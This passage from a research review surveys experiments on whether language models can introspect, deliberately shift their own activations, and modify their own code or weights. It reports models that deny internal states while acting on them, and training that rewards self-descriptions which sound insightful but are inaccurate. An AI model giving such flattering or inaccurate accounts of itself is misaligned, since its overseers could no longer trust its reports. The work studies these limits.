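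The invented reasons are like those people gave for choosing a photograph they had rejected. But whether the model accepted the word depended on its activations before the word appeared. This suggests that the model compares its output with some record of what it was about to write, and that altering the record can fool it.

### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts and two large models whose weights are public. The table shows Lindsey's results next to theirs, which are from the best layer for each measure and exclude incoherent answers.

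| Model | Study | Noticed an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 in 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 in 50 |

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. The wrong guesses were generally common, concrete and pleasant words with no obvious connection to the injected concept.

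Even when a model names the injected concept correctly, self-knowledge may have little to do with it, because injecting a bread vector makes a model more likely to talk about bread anyway. Lindsey considers the detection more interesting than the naming for much the same reason. In one version of their experiment, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection when the question ended. Qwen detected the injection almost as often, but for injections in later layers it named the right concept much less often. Correct names also appeared after about 15 to 43 words of the answer, depending on the layer, while wrong names appeared after about 12.

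Some of Qwen's successes at detecting injected thoughts probably came from a tendency to say yes. At one of the settings where detection worked well, Qwen also agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either of these, so the tendency does not explain all of the successes.

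Singh and colleagues asked what the models were detecting. In Lindsey's design, "someone has altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model detected. The researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B frequently reported injected thoughts on these trials. When the researchers offered a third answer, for manipulation through the text, neither model could reliably distinguish it from altered activations.

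This counts against the claim that the models recognise tampering. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they have some privileged access, because the prompt on the injection trials contained no sign of anything unusual, and a model could correctly detect that something was unusual but be wrong about the cause. Singh and colleagues would add that we cannot tell from the answers alone whether a model has such access or just a simple anomaly detector.

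Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model normally denied that anything had happened, but when they decoded its middle layers as if these were about to produce the next word, they found clear signs of detection, which weakened in the last few layers. Adding a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

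The document also increased the information in the model's answers about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would require log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that this reflects recognition, since the injection could have made the model more likely to produce the right word without recognizing the concept.

### How a model comes to answer yes

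Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, detects injections. They found two important kinds of features, which are patterns of activity in the network that respond to particular things. "Gate" features in later layers push the model towards answering no, and they are most active when nothing has been injected. "Evidence carriers" in earlier layers respond more strongly the further an injection pushes the activations in some direction. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each with a small effect, and together they reduce the gates' activity.

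The researchers tested this by resetting the most important gates to their normal values during an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one, and the model then reported injected thoughts up to 25% of the time. A model in that condition is wrong about its activations in general, although someone has tampered with it.

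Nobody had trained Gemma to detect injections. Before its final stages of training, it reported an injected thought in 42% of trials without one and about as often in trials with one. Macar and colleagues could follow the training of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, step by step. Reliable detection came from preference training, in which the model sees a better and a worse answer to the same request and learns to favour the better one. Training the model to imitate good answers did not produce it. The researchers reproduced the effect of preference training with several kinds of request, so it does not seem to depend on conversations about introspection.

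Training also appears to suppress reports. When the researchers removed a direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, its detection of weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse requests. In a separate experiment, they trained a single vector to improve the reports and kept the rest of the model unchanged. Detection rose by about 75 percentage points for concepts that were not used in training, without any false alarms. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that its network did not register the injection.

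In September 2026, Zou, Sun and colleagues used a stricter task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or nowhere, and the model had to name the place or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use clues from what it had already written. Three smaller models named the right place in 44 to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Without an injection, they answered "none" in 63 to 89% of trials.

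Some results were worse than these averages. When Zou and colleagues labelled the ten places with digits in a shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B gave a false alarm in 87% of the trials without an injection. They had also kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials, so the models would probably do worse on a typical concept.

The researchers traced the answers to attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one word to another. Resetting 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3 or 4% of the total, often changed the answer from a place to "none". One or two heads in a later layer influenced which place the model named. The researchers then gave the middle-layer heads their outputs from an injection at one word, and the later heads their outputs from an injection at a different word. The models named the word used for the later heads in about 38 to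 40% of trials, and the word used for the middle-layer heads in 3 to 5%.

Correct reports also depended on more than the size of the change. For the concepts that models located best, the changes in the input to the middle heads were only slightly larger than for other concepts, but they better matched what those heads pick out. A connection that carries some changes and misses others would produce patchy self-knowledge like people's.

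### Information that the model does not use

Rubin and colleagues compared a model's answers with the information available inside it. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations while it read one of them, and asked it which sentence that was. On the same trials, they used a probe to try to identify the sentence from the model's activations. They repeated this with copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

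| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the information was present and easy to extract, but it did not affect the accuracy of the answers. The probe could identify the sentence 37% of the time before training began, when the weights were still random. An injection leaves traces in later activations simply because each layer works on the output of earlier layers.

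The comparison favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model had no examples. The injection was four times as large as the model's typical activations at that layer. The researchers chose this setting after looking at many others, and the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when they injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0. So 89.6% is not a general measure of how well the model knows its own states.

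Whether the probe shows that the model lacks privileged access depends on how much an outsider is allowed to see. The model has a large advantage over someone who reads only the nine sentences, since that person cannot tell which one the researchers tampered with, but it does worse than someone with the activations and a trained probe. Song and colleagues exclude outsiders with "special knowledge of the situation", which seems clearly to include access to the activations. The probe is better evidence that a model can report successfully without a general ability to inspect its network, since a very simple calculation is enough for this report.

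The two rows of the table are also relevant to step 2 of the argument from missing control, the claim that full self-knowledge depends on control. The model's answers went from chance to nearly 90% correct, although it could not change its weights by intending to at either stage, so something other than control over the weights caused the improvement. The improvement may not be in self-knowledge alone, because early on the model may not have learned to follow questions of any kind.

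### Whether there is anyone to introspect

All these experiments depend on the assumption that a language model is the kind of thing that could introspect, which a sceptic can deny. Introspection is knowledge of one's own mind, but the "I" in a chatbot's answers refers to the assistant, a character whose lines the network has learned to write. The same network can write lines for other characters. On this view, no single subject both has the state and knows about it, because the activations are the network's while the claim to have noticed something is the character's. MacKay had a related doubt about computers in general when he said that they handle only tokens of beliefs.

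Lederman and Mahowald found that, for injections at many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself, so those reports can hardly express self-knowledge. For injections at other layers, it reported them more often in itself. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected injections less often, but still without false alarms, when they removed the user and assistant labels or gave the user the task of detecting them. It became unreliable when they presented the experiment as a story or as a conversation between Alice and Bob. The ability is therefore strongest in the assistant's usual role but not limited to it. Lindsey leaves open whether models connect their internal states with the assistant in particular.

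Experiments like these can establish that a model's answers about itself depend on its own activations, but not that the activations amount to a thought or that anyone is having it. Introspection requires mental states, so if the sceptic is right that models have none, they do not introspect. Their reports could still be accurate and useful, like the readings of a fuel gauge.

### Content, process and implementation

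The evidence is strongest for reports about the content of a model's internal states. Some models can sometimes report that something unusual is active in them when the text gives no sign of it, and less often they can identify it. Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers inject the unusual activity, which does not happen in ordinary use, so nobody knows how accurately models report their normal states.

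The evidence on whether models can report their own processes is mixed. Haiku gave a wrong account of how it adds, while the models that Plunkett and colleagues trained accurately described what drove their choices. People can similarly say how much a kitchen mattered to them but not how they keep a bicycle upright. A useful next test would be to disable one of Haiku's two routes for addition and ask again how it found the answer. If it still described carrying the 1, its explanation would probably not depend on that route.

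No model in these experiments has reported its implementation by introspection. A model may correctly answer that it is a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, but as Lindsey points out, it can do so because it learned the answer in training. Macar and colleagues found Gemma's gates by calculating how strongly each feature pushed the answer towards no, then reset the strongest ones to confirm that they affected the answer. Although Gemma's answers depended on these gates, they did not reveal that the gates existed.

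## Whether language models can change their own internal states on purpose, 2025 to 2026

The researchers who found Gemma's gates could reset them because they controlled the program running the network. Gemma itself cannot change its weights, but it may have some influence over its activations.

### Why a running model cannot change its weights

A language model's weights stay the same while it runs because no step of the calculation stores new values for them. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Wes Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), describe this list as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. In simplified form, a layer does this:

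hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + F(hₗ, Wₗ)

Here hₗ is the list when it reaches layer l, Wₗ is that layer's weights, and F is the layer's calculation, which also uses information from earlier tokens. The weights appear only on the right-hand side because the program reads them to calculate F, then adds the result to the list. Only a different program, such as the optimizer, has instructions to change Wₗ.

If a model formed the intention to strengthen one of its weights, the intention would be a pattern in its activations, h, and would have no direct effect on the weights, W. The model could write "increase weight 500", but this would only add words to the text unless someone had connected its output to a tool for editing weights.

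This limit is stricter than the cyclist's, because she can change her brain by deciding to practise. A language model's weights don't change even if it works through the same sum a thousand times, so it lacks even this indirect control over them.

A language model's activations change with every token. The program running the model saves some of each layer's results in the KV cache, so the model's processing of one sentence can affect how it processes the next. A model controls all of this in a trivial sense, because its weights help determine its activations. A more useful question is whether the activations change in a particular direction when someone asks the model to change them.

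### Thinking about aquariums

Jack Lindsey tested whether Claude models can change their internal states on purpose in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He asked the models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". On other trials he told them not to think about the word. He then measured the cosine similarity, h·v/(|h||v|), between the model's activations h and a vector v that stood for the word. This is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

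Every model represented the word more strongly when Lindsey told it to think about the word than when he told it not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had a similar effect in Claude Opus 4.1. Positive or negative wording alone does not seem to explain this, because "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller difference or none.

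In Opus 4.1, the word faded from the activations by the final layer, where the network chooses its next token. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still present at that layer, as if they were closer to outputting it. Lindsey suspects that thinking about a word uses many of the same mechanisms as talking about it. He also points out that this control may not require introspection, because a model could follow the instruction without registering that it had done so.

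When Lindsey told the models not to think about aquariums, most still represented the word more strongly than unrelated words. This is hard to avoid, since the instruction has to mention aquariums. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader study by Marek Kowalski and colleagues in which models did better. Almost every model made a concept easier to detect in its activations when told to think about it. When told not to, the models made it about as hard to detect as if nobody had mentioned it. The two studies used different baselines, so they don't necessarily conflict.

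Gurnee and colleagues identified the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, immediately or later. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote the numbers, while the words identified from its activations included "thoughts" and "consciousness". When a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, the identified words included "damn".

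Baldelli and colleagues also asked a model to silently count the characters in each line of a passage, and they report that the correct number appeared in its activations. This is harder to explain as an echo of the prompt than the aquarium result, because the prompt doesn't contain the number. But models often track line length without being asked, so the result is evidence of control only if the instruction makes the number's representation stronger.

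These thoughts may appear only at certain points in a sentence. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) asked two models that produce both text and images to copy a neutral sentence while thinking about an object it did not mention. The researchers then turned the activations at each token into pictures. In Show-o2, 97 of the 105 successful readings came from the word "the", and in HunyuanImage-3.0, 12 of 13 came from the final full stop. The object almost never appeared if the researchers had not asked for it. Lindsey's measurements also rose sharply at some tokens but not others, with no obvious pattern.

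The models in these experiments have the same kind of control over their internal states as a person who decides to think of a song. The word "aquariums" is in the instruction, and training has already determined which activations go with that word. A harder test is to give the model only a score and see whether it can find out what raises the score.

### Learning from a score

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* that models could control their activations in a version of neurofeedback. As in their test of self-report, they showed a model up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 according to the model's activations along a chosen direction. They then told the model to imitate one of the labels and checked whether its activations shifted to match that label.

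They measured the effect as d, the difference between the average scores for the two labels divided by the typical spread of the scores. If two bell-shaped sets of scores have a d of 0.5, a score from the higher set will beat one from the lower set about 64% of the time. The effects were clearest for the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences, and weaker for directions that had no obvious meaning and accounted for little of the variation in the activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can control only a small part of their activation space. They compared this with the finding that monkeys could quickly learn only mappings that used their existing patterns of brain activity.

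The model's control was not very precise. For some of the directions along which activations vary most, examples meant to teach the model one direction usually shifted activations along that direction less than examples meant to teach a different one did.

The main result also has a simpler explanation, which Koshiro Aoki and colleagues raised in *In-Context Neurofeedback* in September 2026. If the sentences labelled 1 are mostly about helping people, a model can write another sentence about helping people, and the meaning of that sentence will move the model's activations in the right direction. Anyone who could read the examples could have written a suitable sentence without access to the activations.

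Ji-An and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. In some trials they supplied the final sentence, and the effects became much smaller but did not disappear. Aoki and colleagues replied that the model might still have been preparing to write a moral sentence when the supplied one replaced it. Lindsey made the same criticism and accepted that it also applied partly to his own experiment.

Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the examples and kept the sentence the same throughout:

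1. They told the model to maximise a score, but to reply with one particular sentence every time.
2. A probe read the activations while the model wrote the sentence, and estimated the probability p that the sentence was, for example, positive in tone.
3. The model saw a score of 100p, rounded down. In a second condition the score was reversed, so that a less positive reading earned more points, and in a third it was random.
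4. This continued for 50 turns, and the researchers never explained the score.

The conditions had to be compared because the probe's reading often rose regardless of what the model was rewarded for. For instance, a rise from 50 to 60 when positive readings earn points looks like control, but if the reading rises by the same amount when positive readings lose points, the model is not responding to the score.

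Aoki and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models at five depths, with three kinds of sentence. They recorded the probe's reading and whether the model called the sentence positive. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction, but 24 of these came from the 40 comparisons that involved tone. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45 and the larger Qwen3-32B for only 6. All effects were small, with d below 0.5.

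The researchers concluded that the models had no reliable control, which seems right. But they had corrected for making so many comparisons, and 45 results are still too many to be chance, so something in the models was responding to the scores at least some of the time.

### Letting another model write the sentences

In October 2026, Baldelli and colleagues set out to separate three explanations for why a model's score might move in the right direction. The model might learn from the conversation which sentences score well, use access to its own activations to choose sentences, or change how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. Only the last two would count as control over its activations. The table shows which explanations each set-up leaves open.

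| Explanation | Model writes its own sentences | Another model writes them | Sentence is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning which sentences score well | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| Choosing sentences by using its own activations | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Changing how it processes a sentence | Possible | Possible | Possible |

In the first experiment, each of five models wrote sentences to raise or lower a score computed from either its own activations or those of one of the other four. The researchers calculated the score in 42 ways, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text. On their scale, 100 points covered nearly the whole range of scores for ordinary sentences. They also ran matching sessions with random scores to account for changes unrelated to the feedback.

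The models had to work by trial and error. In one session, a Qwen model scored 78 with a sentence about secrets in an ancient library, then 21 with one about a mysterious artifact. Still, after 20 turns Gemma-4-31B had moved its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. The other three models had moved theirs by no more than a point.

To find out whether access to its own activations had helped a model, the researchers estimated how much it should have moved its own score without that advantage:

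effect ≈ m + a + b

Here m is the average effect when one model writes for another, a is how much better than average the writer is, and b is how much easier than average the other model's score is to move. Suppose m is 5, Gemma's a is 12, and its b is −2 because its score is slightly harder to move than most. Gemma should then move its own score by about 15 points (5 + 12 − 2). If it moved the score by 25, the extra 10 would suggest that it had used information the other writers lacked.

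No model did significantly better on itself than this method predicted. Gemma and Qwen changed the other models' scores about as much as their own. The large effects also can't have come mainly from Gemma and Qwen changing how they processed the sentences, because their scores hardly changed when the two weakest writers wrote the sentences. The models had mostly learned which sentences scored well, as Aoki and colleagues suspected.

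In the second experiment, the researchers inserted the same sentence as the model's reply on each of 30 turns. Seven of ten models showed no control. The other three scored slightly higher when trying to raise the score than when trying to lower it. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap, at 1.8 points. The gap for Qwen3.6-27B was 1.1 points, and Gemma-4-31B's was only 0.4. The two Qwen models showed the effect within a few turns, and telling them how the score worked made no difference.

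The 1.8-point effect is much smaller than the 24 points Gemma achieved by writing its own sentences, but a model could produce it only by processing the same words differently in response to the scores. The researchers acknowledge that random scores might have affected the two instructions differently, which would distort the comparison. They don't claim the effect is introspection and don't yet know how it arises.

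Their method also measures something narrower than Lindsey's. The sessions with random scores used the same instructions as the real ones, so subtracting their results removes any change caused by the instructions alone. A model that responded immediately to "make the score high" and then ignored the scores would show no effect. The small numbers are therefore consistent with the finding that models can think about aquariums when asked, and suggest that working out from a score what to think about is much harder for them.

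### A tool for switching off a state

A model can have more influence over its activations if researchers give it a tool for changing them. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, did this with OLMo-2-32B. They were interested in valence, which means how good or bad a state is, and their experiment went as follows:

1. They recorded the model's activations for passages expressing good states, such as contentment and relief, and bad ones, such as distress and dread. The difference gave them a vector that they could add to the activations to make them more positive, or subtract to make them more negative. This is called steering.
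2. They told the model that it was in a "technical configuration session", steered it for two replies, and described this only as an adjustment.
3. They gave it one tool that would apply the adjustment to its next reply and another that would remove it.
4. In each of eight further rounds they asked how things were going, and the model could use either tool. From the second round on, the steering was active unless the model changed it.

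The model removed the strongest negative steering on about 35% of turns, and negative steering at half that strength on about 21%. It removed positive steering on only 4 to 5% of turns and steering in random directions on about 7%, so it wasn't simply removing anything unusual. It did not clearly seek out positive steering. It applied the strongest positive steering at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when it had not experienced any steering.

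The model also denied having any inner states while removing the negative steering. In one reply, it both wrote "As an AI, I do not have personal experiences" and used the removal tool. Like Gemma's denials, these are weak evidence about what was happening inside the model.

The model's behaviour has several possible explanations. Negative steering makes its writing gloomier, so it could have concluded from its own earlier replies that something was wrong, as an outsider could have done. The steering might also have made words about problems and repairs more likely, including the tool's name. Steering in random directions doesn't rule this out, because those directions have no particular meaning.

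Another of Berg and Kaiser's experiments shows that the text alone can't always explain a model's choices. The model first wrote passages about two imaginary zones without any steering. The researchers then had it process the same text again, steering it only during the passages about one of the zones. They turned the steering off and asked which zone it would rather continue in. More positive steering made it favour the steered zone, although the words were the same in every condition. Five of the seven models they tested clearly showed this effect.

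But the effect doesn't seem specific to the model's own state. Steering the model on passages about visits by somebody called Maya changed its choice about as much as steering it on passages about its own visits. The model seems to have stored something like "that zone is good", which it could do without detecting that its activations had changed.

Removing the steering is indirect control under the definitions used here, because the model needs a tool to do it. The tool lets the model turn off a change that researchers made to its activations, much as someone with a headache can take a pill without knowing how the pill works. Using the tool doesn't change the model's weights or give it any information about them.

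### How this compares with people and monkeys

People and monkeys appear to be much better at neurofeedback than language models, though the experiments gave the models very different opportunities to learn. The effects in the table are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

| Subjects | Feedback | Practice | Lasting changes possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys controlling one neuron | Sound or display, and food | Several sessions | Yes | Firing rate rose by 50 to 500% |
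| People controlling a pattern in visual cortex | Size of a disc, and money | 5 or 10 days | Yes | Produced the pattern more often than by chance on the first day |
| Four models (Aoki and colleagues) | A number | 50 turns | No | Small, inconsistent effects |
| Ten models with a fixed sentence (Baldelli and colleagues) | A number | 30 turns | No | Three models moved the score by up to 2 points |

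Ji-An and colleagues point out that neurofeedback training in people and animals usually takes hours or days, which gives synapses time to change, while their language models could learn only from the conversation. They suggest testing how much this matters by giving people or animals drugs that block lasting changes in synapses. If the subjects then learned about as little as language models do, the original difference in learning would have more to do with whether connections can change than with other differences between brains and computers.

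The monkeys that had only a few hours to learn a new mapping are a closer comparison. They mostly reused patterns they already had, and new patterns took days. A model in a conversation is likewise limited to what its weights already allow. But those monkeys had at least 400 attempts, and the models had no more than 50.

The models may also have explored less. A monkey's neuron varies by itself, so the food always has some variation to reinforce. A person in a scanner can imagine a ladder, then a beach, and watch what happens to the disc. When a model repeats one sentence, its activations vary only because the conversation grows and the scores change. To improve, it would have to compare what it saved from its earlier turns with the scores that followed, work out what had helped, and do more of it. The instructions did not suggest trying different thoughts.

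A fairer experiment would let a model's weights change in response to the score over thousands of attempts. One could object that the model had not changed itself, because the optimizer did the learning. The same objection applies to the people and monkeys, who only had to keep trying while their brains changed their synapses without their directing it.

### Whether introspection needs weights that can change

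Some people go further and argue that, because a model's weights are fixed, it can't introspect the way people do. They argue that human introspection may exist because it changes us. When a woman thinks about why she was rude to a friend, she considers together beliefs and habits that she rarely connects in daily life. If she does this often enough, they become more consistent, and she may behave differently next time. A model can't make its weights more consistent by thinking about itself, so on this view, what it does when asked to introspect is different in kind from human introspection.

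This may well explain why introspection is useful, but it does not show what introspection requires. Similarly, a smoke detector is meant to save lives, but it can detect smoke in an empty house. The woman can notice that she feels guilty before the thought has any lasting effect on her, and she would still have noticed it if she forgot it a minute later.

A model with fixed weights can also change more than the argument implies. It can write down two of its earlier statements, notice that they conflict, and take this into account for the rest of the conversation. The change is lost when the conversation ends, whereas the woman may keep hers for years. This difference is important, but it concerns what happens after introspection. The argument also does not rule out that training might make a model's way of thinking more consistent before anybody talks to it.

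Training may also teach models to describe themselves inaccurately. The optimizer adjusts every weight that contributed to an answer, including the weights behind answers about the model itself. If people reward self-descriptions that sound insightful, the model will learn to produce them whether or not they are true. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is the kind of mistake this would lead to. The problem comes from what training rewards, so a model that could change its own weights would still have it if it were still trying to please people.

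One could test whether lasting change matters by asking two copies of a model to report concepts injected into their activations. One copy's weights would update as it worked, without feedback on whether its answers were right, while the other's would stay fixed. If the argument is correct, the first copy should gradually become better at describing itself, not just at giving answers people like.

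## Agents that rewrite their own code, training data or weights, 2025 to 2026

Models that update their own weights as they work now exist. Researchers have built language models that write the material for their own further training, and agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) that rewrite their own code. If people fail to know their own machinery because they cannot change it at will, systems like these should know theirs better. They do have more control than people, but it is less clear that this control gives them any knowledge of how they work.

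### What changes, and how the system chooses it

Koch sorts self-modification by the deepest thing that changes. A card-sorting test that psychologists use illustrates the three levels. A person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and hears only whether each choice was right, while the experimenter switches the rule without warning. Practice may strengthen her habit of putting red cards in one place, which changes a local rule. If she learns to drop a sorting rule after two mistakes instead of five, she has changed a control rule, which governs how she revises other rules. If she starts sorting for speed instead of accuracy, she has changed the standard by which she judges any further change. In a neural network, the weights are local rules, the optimizer's procedure is a control rule, and the error the optimizer reduces is the standard.

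A change at any level is reflexive if the system's own description of what it is changing, or of how the change works, helps it choose or carry out the change. Otherwise it is blind. In the reaching experiments, implicit adaptation was blind, whereas people who decided to aim at the neighbouring target knew what they were changing. Koch treats depth and reflexivity as separate questions. A system could rewrite the way it learns without having any description of it, or have a detailed description that doesn't affect what it does.

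Koch also proposes a "crossed-opacities" hypothesis. People can describe their goals and strategies fairly well but know little about the machinery underneath. Engineers can read and change the weights and code of current AI systems, although the systems themselves may have no access to them. Koch acknowledges that this compares people's self-knowledge with outside inspection of AI, and says a true reversal would need a machine that used a description of its own operations to change them. 3-LISP, a version of LISP that Brian Smith described in 1984, comes closer to such a machine. A 3-LISP program has a working description of its own interpreter and can act on it, which Hofstadter's LISP program could not do.

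People and language models seem more alike than opposite in their self-knowledge. GPT-4o could report preferences it had acquired in training, but Gemma's answers contained no information about its gates.

### A model that writes its own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write good training material for itself. They called the method SEAL. In their main experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights had to absorb short factual passages:

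1. The model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it. The researchers call this list a self-edit.
2. An optimizer trains the model on the list, which gives it new weights: θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where θ stands for the old weights, SE for the self-edit and SFT for ordinary training on examples.
3. The researchers' program takes the passage away and asks the updated model questions about it.
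4. The program does this with five lists for each of 50 passages, testing each list three times, and keeps the best list for each passage.
5. The optimizer then trains the model to write more lists like the best ones.

Two rounds of this took 1,500 trial updates. The researchers then tested the model with 974 questions about 200 new passages. The table shows how many it answered correctly without seeing the passage, after learning the passages one at a time or all together.

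| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone had almost no effect. Zweiger and colleagues compare the method to the way a student learns more from rewriting her notes than from rereading the textbook. The method also resembles a cyclist's practice, because the model's actions lead to a change in its weights but another process makes the change. The model therefore has indirect control over its weights, which an ordinary language model lacks.

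The model learns which lists work but not why. Zweiger and colleagues note that its weights affect the result of every update, but that showing it the weights would be infeasible. It therefore receives only the passage, which makes the change to its weights blind in Koch's terms.

SEAL also doesn't seem to need much self-knowledge. GPT-4.1 had no access to Qwen's weights, yet when Qwen learned one passage at a time, it learned almost as well from GPT-4.1's statements as from those it wrote itself after SEAL training, with a difference of 0.7 points, or about seven questions. When Qwen learned 200 passages together, its own statements worked better than GPT-4.1's even before SEAL training, so a model may learn better from its own wording. Researchers could test this by having several models write lessons for one another, as Baldelli and colleagues did with scores.

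In a second experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion weights chose how to train instead of writing the training material. It saw a few solved examples of a puzzle from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, then filled in a form that set how fast and how long to train, which parts of the text to learn from, and whether to add variations such as rotated copies. Without training on the examples, it solved none of the eight test puzzles. When it trained with settings it chose, 8 of 40 attempts succeeded at first. After it had learned how to choose settings, using results from 11 other puzzles, 29 of 40 succeeded.

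One set of settings designed by people worked on all eight puzzles. But the researchers had picked puzzles that could be solved with good settings, so this doesn't show that people would always choose better. This experiment comes closer to reflexive change than the first one, because the learning rate affects how the model's weights will change. Still, the model may just have learned to choose settings that had worked before. A better test of self-knowledge would be whether it can predict what different settings would do to it.

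Updates could also damage what the model had learned before. When Zweiger and colleagues gave it one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages fell gradually but did not collapse. Training had rewarded the model only for learning the latest passage. A system that understood its own implementation well enough to tell which changes would disturb old facts could avoid them. The researchers suggest methods that restrict updates in this way, but the training program would do the calculation, and the model would not have to understand it.

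### An agent that edits the code around its model

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave a coding agent access to its own program. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a change would help, but this one only has to try it. The first agent consisted of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round then goes like this:

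1. A program outside the agents picks one from an archive, which at first contains only the original. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature to add.
3. It writes the feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The outside program tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
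5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the best agent's score rose from 14% to 38%. The 38% is probably partly luck, because it was the best of many scores on a small test. On the full Polyglot set, the same agent scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

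The agent's weights never changed. It gained better tools and working methods, such as replacing specific text instead of overwriting a whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. These improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the best one 59.5%. Much of what the agent had found was therefore about how to write code with language models in general, rather than about its own model. In the Polyglot experiment, Claude edited the code, but a different model, OpenAI's o3-mini, ran the edited agent on the tests.

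This is nevertheless a clear case of reflexive change. Koch places the system at the control level, with a standard of evaluation that people set from outside. The agent decides what to alter by using its code and test logs, which describe how it works, but anyone else could read them too. In one comparison, the researchers had the original agent make all the changes to its descendants. The scores improved at first, then levelled off. Later agents seem to have made better changes because they were better programmers, which does not mean that they had special access to themselves. One could test for such access by having two equally skilled agents with different code edit both themselves and each other.

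Several later systems can edit more of the process or select among the results differently. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by all its descendants. This makes sense because a weak agent can have strong descendants, as happened twice in the ancestry of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, another 2026 system, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself and has improved at tasks in more than one field.

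| System | What it edits | What carries out the edit | What it has to go on | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, passages | Weights | An optimizer, using statements the model wrote | The passage | Questions without the passage |
| SEAL, puzzles | Weights | An optimizer, using settings the model chose | Solved examples and a list of settings | Another puzzle of the same kind |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code around a fixed model | The agent | Its code and test logs | Coding tasks |
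| Huxley-Gödel Machine | An agent's code | The agent | Its code and test results | Coding tasks, and how its descendants are likely to do |
| Hyperagents | An agent's code and its procedure for changing it | The agent | Both of these as editable code | Tasks in several fields |

The systems that change weights cannot read them, and those that can read what they change are reading code.

### Testing on copies

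The Darwin Gödel Machine didn't have to predict which changes would work, because it could make a new version of an agent and test it. People also learn by trial and error, but they can't test a change on a copy of their brain. Copies also reduce the danger, described by Koch, that a change to the parts that make changes can spoil every later change. For example, an agent that breaks its own editing tool can't use that tool to fix it. The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves the broken agent out of its archive and keeps the parent.

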